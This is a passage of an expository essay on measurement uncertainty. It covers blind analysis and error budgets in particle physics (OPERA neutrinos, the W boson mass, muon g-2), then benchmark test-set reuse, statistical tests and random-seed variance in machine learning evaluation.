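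The total is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, as for the Higgs mass. Physicists call this combining errors in quadrature. If a and b are two errors in the same result, the square of their sum is a² + 2ab + b². When the errors are independent, 2ab is positive as often as negative and averages zero, leaving a² + b². The ten squares in the table add up to 5,864, and the square root of that is 76.6. The published total is 76 because the team used unrounded figures. Adding the ten errors directly would give 220, which would be right only if every error were at its limit and shifted the result in the same direction.

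The rule fails for errors that are not independent. Muon runs from different years used much of the same equipment and had most of the same faults, so the team treated the runs' systematic errors as fully correlated. Combining all six runs reduced the statistical error from 114 ppb for the last three runs to 98 ppb, but the systematic error stayed at 78 ppb.

### Fitting the uncertain quantities

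Physicists can also include the uncertain quantities in the calculation that produces the answer. Forde and Paganini give the general formula:

> L(μ, ν) = P(x; μ, ν) · P(z; ν)

Here μ is the quantity that physicists want to measure, ν stands for the nuisance parameters, x is the main data, and z is control data from a separate set of events. P(x; μ, ν) is the probability of getting the main data for given values of μ and ν. The two probabilities multiply because the sets of data are independent. Their product, L, is the likelihood, and the best estimates of μ and ν are the values that make it largest. Because ν appears in both factors, a value of ν that explains the main data but fits the control data badly makes the control-data factor small, which reduces L.

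In an invented example, a search finds 130 events in its signal region. They include an unknown number of signal events, μ, and of background events, ν. A control region contains no signal but should collect four times as much background, and it holds 400 events. Random counts of this kind follow the Poisson distribution, in which the probability of n events when m are expected is mⁿe⁻ᵐ/n!. The likelihood is therefore

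> L(μ, ν) = P(130; μ + ν) · P(400; 4ν)

It is largest when ν is 100 and μ is 30, because both expected counts then match the data exactly.

Setting μ to 0 and refitting ν tests whether background alone could explain the data. The control region should then have four-fifths of the 530 events, so the best value of ν is 530/5, or 106. This fit predicts 106 events where the search found 130, and 424 where it found 400. The natural logarithm of its likelihood is 3.22 below its maximum. For a bell curve, the logarithm falls by d²/2 at a distance of d sigma from the peak, so the signal has a significance of √(2 × 3.22), or 2.5 sigma.

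The same calculation shows how the significance depends on the control data:

| Knowledge of the background | Best ν if there is no signal | Estimated signal | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be exactly 100 | 100 | 30 ± 11 | 2.9 sigma |
| 400 events in a control region with 4 times the background | 106 | 30 ± 12 | 2.5 sigma |
| 25 events in a control region with a quarter of the background | 124 | 30 ± 23 | 1.2 sigma |

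To find the errors, physicists move μ away from 30 until the log-likelihood has fallen by ½, readjusting ν at each step. Porter tested this procedure in simulations with very few events. When the expected background was half an event and the expected signal was at least two events, the 68% intervals contained the true value close to 68% of the time. He warned that the method was still not reliable enough for judging whether a signal was real.

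More control data would reduce the uncertainty in ν, but only if the formula is right. The factor of 4 in the example is an assumption. If the control region really collects 3.5 times as much background, the best estimate of the background in the signal region is 114, and the signal shrinks from 30 to 16. A larger control sample would not reveal the mistake. Physicists would have to suspect the factor, treat it as another nuisance parameter and find data to measure it.

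### Neutrinos that seemed to beat light

In September 2011, the OPERA experiment reported a result that would have contradicted Einstein's theory of relativity. Its detector, under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, recorded neutrinos from CERN, about 730 kilometres away. They seemed to arrive earlier than light would have, by

> 60.7 ± 6.9 (stat) ± 7.4 (syst) nanoseconds

A nanosecond is a billionth of a second. Adding the two errors in quadrature gives 10.1, so the effect was six sigma.

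OPERA's analysis was blind. The physicists deliberately used out-of-date timing calibrations from 2006, which gave a meaningless difference of more than 1,000 nanoseconds from the travel time of light, and put in the right ones only at the end. CERN then sent much shorter bursts of neutrinos so that OPERA could time them individually. Twenty neutrinos appeared to arrive early by almost the same amount as before. This ruled out a mistake about the shape of the original, longer pulses, but it could not rule out a clock error because OPERA was still using the same clock.

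The main cause was a badly connected optical fibre, which delayed the time signal to the detector's clock by about 73 nanoseconds. The clock also ran slightly fast, which had a smaller effect in the opposite direction. After correcting both faults, the collaboration found an early arrival of 6.5 nanoseconds, with statistical and systematic errors each between 7 and 9 nanoseconds. This result is consistent with travel at the speed of light.

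Blinding could not have caught this fault, because the cable delayed the signal whether or not anyone knew the answer. The error budget allowed for delays in the timing system, but only those expected with a working connection. The loose cable added a delay about ten times the total systematic error. Physicists found the fault because the result was so hard to believe that they kept checking the equipment. If the cable had instead hidden a real effect and given a measured speed exactly equal to that of light, they would have had much less reason to look.

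### A peak that faded and a mass in dispute

In December 2015, the ATLAS and CMS experiments reported more pairs of photons than expected at a combined mass of about 750 GeV. ATLAS eventually calculated a local significance of 3.9 sigma for its excess, which fell to about 2.1 sigma after allowing for the look-elsewhere effect. By August 2016, each experiment had roughly four times as much new data, and the excess had disappeared.

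Blinding protects against adjusting an analysis to strengthen a peak, but it doesn't remove a peak that arose by chance. The safeguards against a chance peak here were the correction for the number of places searched and the five-sigma threshold. The first result also showed which mass to check, so the new data could test the peak without another large search. Theorists had already written hundreds of papers about the excess, although it had not reached five sigma.

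The mass of the W boson, a particle that carries the weak nuclear force, is a harder case because more data have not settled its value. The CDF experiment at Fermilab published its final measurement in 2022. The values below are in MeV, or thousandths of a GeV.

| Source | W boson mass (MeV) |
|---|---|
| Standard Model prediction | 80,357 ± 6 |
| CDF, 2022 | 80,433.5 ± 9.4 |
| CMS, 2024 | 80,360.2 ± 9.9 |

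CDF's error has a statistical part of 6.4 and a systematic part of 6.9. CDF's value is about seven sigma above the prediction, while the CMS value agrees with the prediction. If the two experiments' errors are independent, the difference between their values has an error of √(9.4² + 9.9²), or 13.7. The values differ by 73.3, which is 5.4 sigma.

Chance is therefore a poor explanation, and at least one of the error budgets probably omits or underestimates a source of error. CDF hid its result behind a secret offset during the analysis, so its physicists could not have steered the mass towards a preferred value. But a hidden offset does not test the detector calibration or the model of how W bosons form and move, and both experiments depend on these. An ATLAS measurement of 80,366.5 ± 15.9, also from 2024, supports the lower value. However, experiments at the same laboratory rely on some of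 the same theoretical calculations, so their agreement is not conclusive.

### The muon's hidden clock

The muon experiment used two levels of blinding. Physicists outside the collaboration set the detectors' clock to a secret rate between 39.997 and 39.999 million ticks per second, instead of 40 million. That range is 50,000 ppb wide, about 360 times the final error of 139 ppb for the last three runs. Five teams then analysed the rotation rate separately, each with its own secret offset in the software (Aguillard et al.).

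When the teams had finished, they switched to a common offset so that they could compare results without seeing the answer. The comparison exposed small problems in two of the seven analyses that went into the average, and the teams corrected them by a few parts per billion. The collaboration learned the clock's true rate only after it had fixed everything else. The combined result from all six runs was

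> (g − 2)/2 = 0.001165920705 ± 0.000000000148

This is an error of 127 ppb.

The earlier runs show that a careful blind analysis can still miss errors. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.20 ppm* (2023) also used a hidden clock and separate teams, and gave a systematic error of 70 ppb for the second and third runs. By 2025, the collaboration had found that the result needed three corrections, for a small change in the detectors' response, the shape of a stray magnetic field, and a sign error in a formula. All three shifted the result in the same direction, by a total of 98 ppb, or 1.4 times its systematic error.

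This did not overturn the result, because the statistical error was much larger and the total error was 215 ppb. The system also deserves credit, because the collaboration settled the corrections before it unblinded its last three runs, so nobody could have chosen those corrections to make the old and new results agree.

In 2023, the muon experiment's result differed by 5.0 sigma from a theoretical prediction published in 2020, which might have meant an undiscovered particle. But the experiments that supplied data for that prediction disagreed with one another. In 2025, theorists issued a new prediction that used computer simulations of the strong nuclear force instead of those data, and it agreed with the measured value. More care in the measurement could not have corrected the earlier prediction.

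### Golub's case against blinding

Golub argues that physicists have adopted blind analysis, a burdensome practice, to fix a problem that may not exist. He accepts that blinding would help in cases like those Galison describes, in which experimenters stopped looking for faults once they got the expected answer, but he finds surprisingly little evidence that such bias is common. He also thinks that hiding data makes systematic errors harder to find and can conceal unexpected discoveries.

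He is right that the history of physical constants gives only weak evidence, but Klein and Roodman also calculate how little bias it takes to create a false signal. Suppose that a search starts with 2,500 background events where a signal might appear and applies ten selection rules, each of which should keep 90%. About 872 events should survive, with a random variation of √872, or 30. If tuning makes each rule keep 1% more events than it should, the surplus after all ten rules is 1.01¹⁰ − 1, or 10.5%. That is 91 extra events, which would look like a three-sigma signal. Klein and Roodman concede that biasing every rule by 1% would take some effort or luck.

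Harrison gives the example of the ζ, a new particle with a mass of about 8.3 GeV that the Crystal Ball collaboration reported in 1984. Its physicists had chosen their selection rules while looking at the data, and the peak vanished when they dropped one of the rules. They later analysed a second batch of data blind and found no particle. New data alone might have exposed the mistake, but blinding prevented them from tuning the rules to the second batch as well.

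Golub's examples of the drawbacks of blinding vary in strength. KTeV had to reveal the sign of its answer early because hiding it prevented a full study of the systematic errors. This supports his point that blinding can interfere with an analysis, although KTeV solved the problem by removing only that layer of blinding and keeping the offset.

Golub also cites the physicist Burton Richter, who missed a rare pion decay that was plainly visible in his data, as a case of blinding obstructing an experiment. But Richter does not mention hiding any data. He says he concentrated on reducing background because an earlier experiment had set a limit a hundred times below the true rate. His story shows the danger of not looking at the signal, which is also a danger of hidden-box analysis, but it also shows how an earlier result can mislead an experimenter.

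Golub also criticises a group in Irvine, California, that tested the law of gravity without knowing the exact mass of one of its weights. The group published its blind result even though it had since improved the analysis, and published the improvements later. Golub says the group published an analysis "known to be wrong". Klein and Roodman say only that a better analysis followed. Publishing both versions lets readers see what changed after the unblinding.

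The muon experiment is evidence against Golub's broader claim that blinding impedes the search for systematic errors, since its physicists found three such errors while their new result was still hidden. They could do this because they had hidden only a clock rate and could inspect the rest of the data. Hiding a whole region of the data makes the search harder, as the physicists at LUX recognised.

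Klein and Roodman recommend independent teams for catching mistakes but consider blinding a more direct defence against bias. Oser explains that independent teams may not prevent bias because, if the first team is wrong, the second may stop checking as soon as it gets the same answer. The muon teams avoided this by each working with a different offset.

### Where blinding is still not routine

Roodman told Symmetry that blind analyses were already "pretty standard in the particle physics world". The main exception is exploratory work, in which physicists don't know what they are looking for. BaBar generally did not blind such searches. One of them led to the discovery of an unexpected particle, the D*sJ(2317), in 2003, but Porter urged extreme caution because similar searches had often misled people. Klein and Roodman also doubt that any blinding method can work when physicists select events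 by looking at them one at a time.

Physicists outside particle physics were slower to accept blind analysis. Oser said in a 2010 talk that he had seen more "fighting and acrimony" over blinding than over almost any other topic in physics. Some researchers studying the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, told him they did not need blinding because they would publish their data for others to check. He replied that a whole community can share the same expectation about the result.

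Astronomers later met at a workshop to discuss blinding for large sky surveys. One group planned to distort its galaxy images before analysing them, so that earlier results about the universe's expansion would not influence the analysis. Symmetry reported that some scientists remained unconvinced. Blind analyses are harder to design and take longer, and people who spend weeks studying simulated signals can feel they have wasted their time.

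## Machine learning to 2016: a shared test set in place of error bars

While particle physicists were taking up blind analysis, machine learning researchers adopted a different safeguard. They trained competing systems on the same data, scored them on the same held-out examples, and treated a higher score as evidence of a better method. This put an end to many claims that nobody could check, but it also let researchers settle disputes by ranking methods without asking how uncertain each score was.

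### What the funders wanted

In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build "a significant portion of a visual system". *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) uses the project as an example of the promises that early artificial intelligence research came nowhere near fulfilling. DARPA, the US defence research agency, had paid for much of this early research. After funding cuts and disappointments, its staff had to decide whether anyone had made progress.

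In interviews for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), senior language researchers remembered DARPA's "patient money", funding that did not require results. Groups showed small demonstrations, and colleagues judged these by whether a machine had done the same thing before.

An alternative to error bars came from speech recognition. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) credits Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA with developing the common task method in the 1980s. A sponsor chose one problem, such as transcribing recorded speech, gave every team the same training data, and scored each system on examples the teams had not seen. With DARPA's sponsorship and IBM's data, the method soon spread through speech recognition and machine translation.

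DARPA got a score that did not depend on a team's own account of its success. It could see which team was ahead and whether errors were falling from year to year. For these purposes, ranking the teams mattered more than estimating precisely how each system would perform elsewhere. DARPA later made scores a condition of funding. One interviewee summed up the agency's attitude under Anthony Tether, who became director in 2001, as "show me the metrics".

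Researchers outside these contests got common tests from shared data sets. In the late 1980s David Aha, then a graduate student, created the UCI repository, a collection of data sets that anyone could download. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), researchers had long split data into training and test sets, but reusing the same data sets as benchmarks was new.

### ImageNet and AlexNet

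ImageNet applied the method to photographs on a much larger scale. Its creators collected images through web search engines and paid at least ten online workers to check each label. In an annual contest that began in 2010, programs sorted images into 1,000 classes, including 90 breeds of dog. A program could make five guesses for each image and scored a point if one of them matched the label.

In 2012 AlexNet, a convolutional neural network, beat its competitors by about 11 percentage points. Such a network learns to detect small patterns from examples and applies the same detectors across the whole image. Other researchers quickly adopted these networks. The best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015.

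AlexNet's lead on ImageNet was so large that an error bar would not have changed anyone's mind about it. The test set had roughly 100 images per class, or 100,000 in total, so the standard error of a score was at most √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100,000), or 0.16 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of at most 0.22 points, and AlexNet's lead was about fifty times that. ImageNet's organisers also calculated confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the test images and rescoring the programs, and found that the scores barely changed.

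A lead of a few tenths of a point needs more care, and researchers had already proposed methods for judging one.

### Statistical tests that did not become general

In *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science*, Langley (1988) argued that most learning algorithms were too complex for formal analysis, so the field would have to rely heavily on experiments. He thought it was well placed to do so because its researchers could control a wide range of factors, which made their work more like physics or chemistry than astronomy.

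Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, distinguished two questions that such experiments might answer. The first is how accurate one finished program is, which matters to a company selling an instrument that classifies blood cells. The second is which learning method usually produces the more accurate program, which matters to a company selling an email filter that keeps learning from its users. The second question is harder because the result depends on the choice of training data and any random starting weights as well as the choice of test data. Mislabelled test examples add further error.

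Dietterich compared five statistical tests by their false positive rates, or how often they detected a difference between two equally good methods. A test at the usual 5% level should do this one time in twenty.

| Test | False positives | Training runs per method |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two error rates as if they came from separate test sets | Too many in some situations | 1 |
| t test on repeated random splits | Far too many | Often dozens |
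| t test on ten-part cross-validation | Somewhat too many | 10 |
| McNemar's test | Few | 1 |
| 5×2 cross-validation test | Acceptable | 10 |

He warned mainly about repeated random splits, a common procedure when data were scarce. Researchers divided their examples at random, trained both methods on one part, tested them on the other, and recorded the difference in accuracy. After repeating this many times, they applied a t test, which divides the average difference by its estimated standard error.

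The t test treats every repetition as an independent observation, but all the repetitions draw on the same small collection of examples. If that collection happens to favour one method, most of the splits will favour it too. Suppose that each difference has variance σ² (the square of its standard deviation) and that any two differences have a correlation of ρ. The average of J differences then has a variance of

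> σ² × (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

while the t test will typically estimate it as σ²(1 − ρ)/J. In an invented case with 30 splits and a correlation of one third, the true variance is 16 times the estimate, so the true standard error is four times too large for the test. Two equally good methods would appear significantly different about 61% of the time. With 100 splits, the figure would rise to 78%. Extra splits make the error bar narrower without adding information, much as extra readings from a misprinted ruler do.

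Dietterich's own proposal, the 5×2 test, limits the overlap. It divides the data in half, trains on each half while testing on the other, and repeats the process five times with new halves. For methods too expensive to train ten times, he recommended McNemar's test, which uses only the examples on which two programs disagree:

> (|a − b| − 1)² / (a + b)

Here a is the number of examples that only the first program got wrong, and b the number only the second got wrong. If the programs are equally accurate, the result exceeds 3.84 at most about 5% of the time. Suppose they score 82% and 80% on the same 1,000 examples, with a = 30 and b = 50. The formula gives 4.5, which is significant at the 5% level. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate test sets would put the lead at only 1.1 standard errors. But McNemar's test covers only one training run of each method, so it can't show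 whether the same method would win after retraining.

Dietterich left open how to compare methods across many data sets, which he called "perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in machine learning". Janez Demšar addressed this question in 2006. For two methods, he recommended a test that ranks the data sets by how much the methods' results differ, then compares the ranks of the data sets where one method did better with the ranks of those where the other did. This keeps one data set with an unusually large difference from dominating the result. For three or more methods, he recommended ranking the methods on each data set.

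Demšar also found no consensus on statistical testing among papers at ICML, one of the field's main conferences. Thirteen years later, Forde and Paganini wrote that the tests proposed by Dietterich, Demšar and others were still "not ubiquitous". One reason is probably that training a large network ten times takes a lot of computing. That can't be the only reason, because McNemar's test needs only one trained copy of each program and a list of its mistakes.

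### Hidden labels, visible scores

A held-out test set gives some of the protection of a blind analysis. The training program has no access to the test labels, so it cannot memorise them, and a researcher cannot drop awkward test examples without departing from the common benchmark. The closest equivalent in physics is the divided data sample.

Using a test set resembles blind analysis in physics only until the score appears. Physicists are expected to publish a blind result once they uncover it. In machine learning, the test labels are hidden from the program, but researchers see the score, and if it is disappointing they can change the model and test it again. They usually publish only the best version.

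In a summary of his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), Moritz Hardt writes that statisticians prescribed locking test sets in a vault, while machine learning researchers put them on the internet. More than 15,000 papers have reported results on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images in ten classes. Most researchers using ImageNet developed and tested their models on the same public validation set.

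### How repeated use inflates a score

Choosing the best of several scores is enough to create a bias. Suppose that a researcher builds many versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%. Their measured scores will scatter around 80%, and the researcher reports the highest. If each version's luck is independent, the average reported score is:

| Test examples | Standard error | Best of 20 versions | Best of 100 versions |
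|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 82.4% | 83.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 80.7% | 81.0% |
| 50,000 | 0.2 | 80.3% | 80.4% |

On fresh data, the winning version would fall back to 80%. This is the look-elsewhere effect again, with model versions in place of positions on a histogram. Large test sets reduce the inflation, and so does similarity between the versions, because similar versions tend to be right or wrong on the same examples.

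Feedback from test scores can do much more harm if a researcher combines it across many submissions. In a contest with 1,000 yes-or-no questions, a contestant who knows nothing about the subject could submit 500 sets of random answers and keep the roughly 250 that score above 50%. These would score about 51.3% on average. The contestant could then answer each question by majority vote among them. The small advantages add up while much of the noise cancels, so the final entry would score about 65% on the test, but 50% on new questions.

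In this example, the scores alone contained enough information about the labels to raise the result by 15 points. An honest researcher who keeps every adjustment that improves the test score does something similar, though less efficiently.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, examined how much almost a decade of reuse had inflated scores. They collected new photographs from Flickr, the image-sharing site that supplied the original pictures, choosing uploads from a similar period. At least ten online workers checked each image under the original instructions. The final set had 10,000 images, none of which had influenced the existing models.

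Every model did worse on the new images. The table counts only a model's first guess, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 [82.5, 83.2] | 72.2 [71.3, 73.1] | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5 [82.2, 82.8] | 72.2 [71.3, 73.1] | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 [77.9, 78.7] | 67.0 [66.1, 67.9] | 21 | 21 |
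| VGG-19 | 74.2 [73.8, 74.6] | 61.9 [60.9, 62.8] | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 [56.1, 57.0] | 44.0 [43.0, 45.0] | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1 [34.7, 35.5] | 24.1 [23.2, 24.9] | 65 | 65 |

The accuracies fell by 11 to 14 points, far outside the published intervals, yet the order hardly changed. Recht and colleagues divided the fall into three parts:

> drop = inflation from reusing the old test + difference between the two sets of images + chance

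Chance could account for only about one point of the drop. Comparing older models with newer ones helped separate the other two causes. Newer models came after more years of tuning on the same images, so they should have lost the most if reuse had inflated the scores, but they lost slightly less than older models. Each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and the equivalent figure for a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test was 1.7 points. This is good evidence that the progress was real, although reuse could still have inflated every model's score by the same amount.

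The difference between the images was a more likely cause. The team built two more test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs, changing only how many workers had to agree that an image fitted its label. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the main new set, 3.2 lower on the second and 2.1 higher on the third, which used the images with the most agreement. A claim about how well a model recognises photographs in general would have to include this 14-point range as a systematic error. The confidence intervals in the table, most of them less than a point either way, do not cover it.

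*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced a systematic error in the replication itself to the way Recht's team matched the new images to the old ones. The team estimated each image's difficulty from the share of workers who accepted its label, but about ten workers per image give only a rough estimate. Engstrom and colleagues compare the problem to matching fair coins with coins that always land heads. If someone flips each coin in a large pile of fair coins ten times and keeps those that land heads every time, the two groups look identical, but the fair coins will still land tails about half the time when flipped again.

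Likewise, many of the new images had reached their agreement scores partly by luck. When 40 workers judged each image again, they accepted the label 85.2% of the time for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new test was harder than intended. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues could not explain 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7 ± 1.0 point drop in accuracy. This leaves even less room for reuse of the original test set to have inflated scores.

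Contests on the Kaggle website allow a more direct check. Contestants see their scores on one part of the test data throughout, but the organisers decide the winner on another part that nobody could tune against. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 contests in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Among the best entries, the first score was typically inflated by less than one percentage point. Some of the inflation was real, since in several large contests the gaps between the scores were bigger than a simple model of chance predicted.

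### Why rankings survive

Recht's team offered a simple model of why scores can fall while the order stays the same. Each image has a difficulty, each program has a skill s, and the program is more likely to be right when its skill exceeds the difficulty. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the program's accuracy is

> Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. All programs face the same μ and σ, so the one with greater skill always has the higher accuracy. Suppose that σ is 1 and two programs have skills of 2 and 1.5. When μ is 0, they score 92% and 86%. On harder images, with μ at 1, they score 76% and 64%. Both scores fall, but the order holds, and the better program loses less, as in the replication.

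Recht and colleagues suggest two explanations for the limited harm from reusing the test set. The first is that researchers, by paying attention only to new records, may unintentionally follow a rule similar to the Ladder, an algorithm by Avrim Blum and Hardt. The Ladder reports a new score only when an entry beats the previous best by a clear margin, which gives contestants little information about the labels. The second is that researchers were testing similar networks trained in similar ways, which left few chances to find one that suited the test set by luck. The replication gave little reason to prefer either explanation.

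Hardt concludes that the main scientific product of benchmarks is rankings rather than accuracies. The strongest support comes from ImageNot, a data set of noisy web images that its creators designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. They trained the main network designs of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. On this view, the missing error bars did little harm, because they would have described accuracies that did not carry over to other data.

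The defence works best for large differences. PNASNet led NASNet by 0.4 points on the original images, but on the new ones their scores were equal to the nearest tenth and NASNet ranked first. Liao, Taori and colleagues report in *Are We Learning Yet?* that different settings in the scoring program can change a translation system's score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by up to 1.8 points, while the best two systems on one translation benchmark were 0.14 points apart.

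*Position* (2025) notes that rankings are stable only when all the models learn from the same data. ImageNet contestants largely met this condition, but developers of language models choose their own training text, so a weaker model may score higher because it has seen more material like the test. Hardt suggests giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. He adds that a ranking averaged over many tasks is less stable than a ranking on one, since adding weak models to the comparison can change the order of the top models.

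The test data must also be independent. The exceptions among the Kaggle contests included one with only 90 visible test cases and another with about 4,000 recordings from seven people. Recordings from the same person resemble one another, so the second test set contained much less information than its size suggests. In CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, about 10% of the test images had duplicates in the training set.

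Even a perfectly stable ranking of models does not show how often the best one will be wrong. Recht and colleagues made this point about claims that programs had matched human accuracy on ImageNet. People did about equally well on the old and new CIFAR-10 images, including the new ones that models most often got wrong, so a program that matches a person on one set of photographs may do worse than that person on the next.

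## 2017 to 2021: how much results depend on the random seed

Between 2017 and 2021, several groups retrained published methods many times to measure seed variance, the spread of results when only the random seed changes. This spread was often as large as the improvements reported in papers, so a method could win a comparison because of a lucky seed. In some comparisons, though, the seed hardly mattered, and in others the amount of tuning mattered more.

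### Two groups of five

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. It gathers its own experience, so chance events early in training can change the data it learns from later. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, ten times with the same algorithm (TRPO) and settings, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average reward over training. The curves differed so much that a t test gave a p-value of 0.0016, as if they came from different algorithms.

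*Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) had already described similar splits for TRPO and another algorithm, DDPG. It also noted that some well-known code included a routine for finding the best seed. Five or fewer runs were normal at the time. Of seven earlier papers that Henderson and colleagues listed, five reported averages over three to nine runs, and the other two reported only their best few runs.

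A single split cannot show how often chance produces a large gap. To estimate this, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, repeatedly drew two groups from 42 runs of DDPG and tested whether the groups differed. With five seeds in each group, a t test that allows for unequal spreads gave false positives slightly more often than the intended 5%, while a bootstrap test gave them about 10% of the time. A suitable t test therefore gives reasonable protection even with five seeds, but it can still fail. In another comparison, Colas and colleagues got a p-value of 0.031 from two groups running the same DDPG code.

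Running more seeds cannot remove differences between implementations of the same algorithm. Henderson and colleagues ran three implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with networks of the same size. The average rewards, with standard errors from five seeds, were 1,939 ± 140, 834 ± 317 and 205 ± 256. If a paper compares a new method with the weakest implementation, its claim to beat TRPO has a systematic error.

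### A reversed ranking in language tagging

*Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2017) found a similar problem in programs that mark the names of people, places and organisations in text. Ma and Hovy had published a program that scored higher than an earlier one by Lample and colleagues, and called the improvement significant. Reimers and Gurevych reran both programs, changing only the seed. The scores are F1 percentages, which combine the share of names a program finds with the share of its answers that are right.

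| System | Published score | Reruns | Lowest | Median | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Hovy | 91.21 | 86 | 89.99 | 90.64 | 91.00 | 0.24 |
| Lample and colleagues | 90.94 | 41 | 90.19 | 90.81 | 91.14 | 0.18 |

The reruns reversed the published order, and none of the 86 runs of Ma and Hovy's system reached its published score. The medians differ by only 0.17 points, so comparing a single run of each system would often rank them wrongly. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, the better system would score higher in about 72% of such comparisons.

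The two systems differed mainly in how they represented the letters in each word. Reimers and Gurevych tried both designs with everything else held equal and found no significant difference on this task. The gap between the two systems therefore probably came from something other than how they represented letters.

Researchers often train several copies of a system and choose the one with the best score on a development set, which is separate from the test set. But that copy may not do best on the test set. The copy of Lample's system with the best development score got 90.31 on the test, while the runner-up got 91.00.

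Reimers and Gurevych trained 1,830 network configurations across five language tasks, each with two random seeds. The median difference in score between the two seeds ranged from 0.17 points, for labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, to 0.72 points, for marking every mention of a person or thing. In the most extreme case, the two scores were 82.5 and 74.3.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

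Suppose that two methods each have a seed standard deviation of σ, and that a researcher averages n runs of each. The two averages have independent errors, which combine in quadrature:

> standard error of the difference = √( σ²/n + σ²/n ) = σ√(2/n)

If σ is 1 point and there are three seeds per method, the standard error of the difference between two methods is 0.82 points. A measured gain of 1 point is then only 1.2 standard errors, and two equally good methods would differ by at least that much 22% of the time. Three runs per method also give a poor estimate of σ, so a t test would typically require a gap of about 2.3 points and would detect a real 1-point gain only about one time in six.

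Power analysis works out how many runs would be enough. For significance at the 5% level, the measured gain must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true gain must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.80 in total. Setting the gain equal to 2.80 × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

> n = 2 × 2.80² × (σ / gain)²

For a gain of 1 point and a σ of 1 point, n is 15.7, or 16 seeds per method. Halving the gain quadruples the number:

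| True gain, if σ is 1 point | Seeds per method |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 4 |
| 1 point | 16 |
| 0.5 points | 63 |
| 0.25 points | 251 |

A t test needs one or two more seeds than this, because it has to estimate σ from the same runs.

Colas and colleagues applied the method to two variants of DDPG. With five seeds each, one variant led by 1,382 points, but the t test gave a p-value of 0.1. They calculated that the test would miss a real difference of that size 51% of the time with five seeds and 19% of the time with ten. When they used ten seeds, the p-value fell to 0.0037.

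The weak point in choosing the number of seeds is the estimate of the standard deviation, σ, which has to come from a pilot study. To detect a gain of 0.9 standard deviations in one direction, a researcher needs 17 seeds per method. A five-seed pilot can easily underestimate σ by 40%, and the researcher would then plan for only seven seeds per method. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot, which is more than the 17 per method needed in this example.

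### The best of ten

Reporting only the best run adds a bias to this noise. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018) calculated this bias in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*. If F(x) is the chance that one run scores below x, the chance that ten independent runs all do is F(x)^10. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of five is 1.16 above. With a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds, a researcher who reports the best of ten therefore gains about 1.5 points by luck.

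The gain from reporting only the best run grows with the number of runs, and papers often left that number out. Bajgar and colleagues looked at more than ten papers that used one popular reading-comprehension benchmark. None gave a confidence interval or a statistical test, and most reported the best model without saying how many they had trained. In a text search of the 194 papers at ICLR 2017, a leading deep learning conference, 174 had a heading that mentioned experiments, but only 11 contained the phrase "confidence interval".

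Choosing the best run on separate validation data reduces the bias. If validation and test scores have a correlation of ρ, the chosen run's expected test score is

> average + ρ × σ × 1.54

For Lample's tagging system, Reimers and Gurevych measured a rank correlation of 0.23. Using that figure for ρ cuts the bonus from 1.54 standard deviations to 0.35. But such a weak correlation also means the reported score is little better than a random draw from all the runs.

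Reporting the best run can still be reasonable, because a company may train several copies of a model and deploy the best. Bajgar and colleagues accept this argument and propose using a larger set of runs to estimate the expected best of a stated number, such as five. Two laboratories can then compare their methods fairly even if one trained five copies and the other fifty.

Another remedy is to retrain the best combination of settings found in a search, because the top result is usually partly due to a lucky seed. *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (2018) describes trying 100 combinations for each model, then training the best one seven more times and reporting the average and standard deviation.

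### Equal tuning

Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose before training, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights. Researchers usually tune the hyperparameters of their own method more carefully than those of the methods they compare it with. Averaging over seeds doesn't correct for this, because every run of a poorly tuned method uses the same poor settings.

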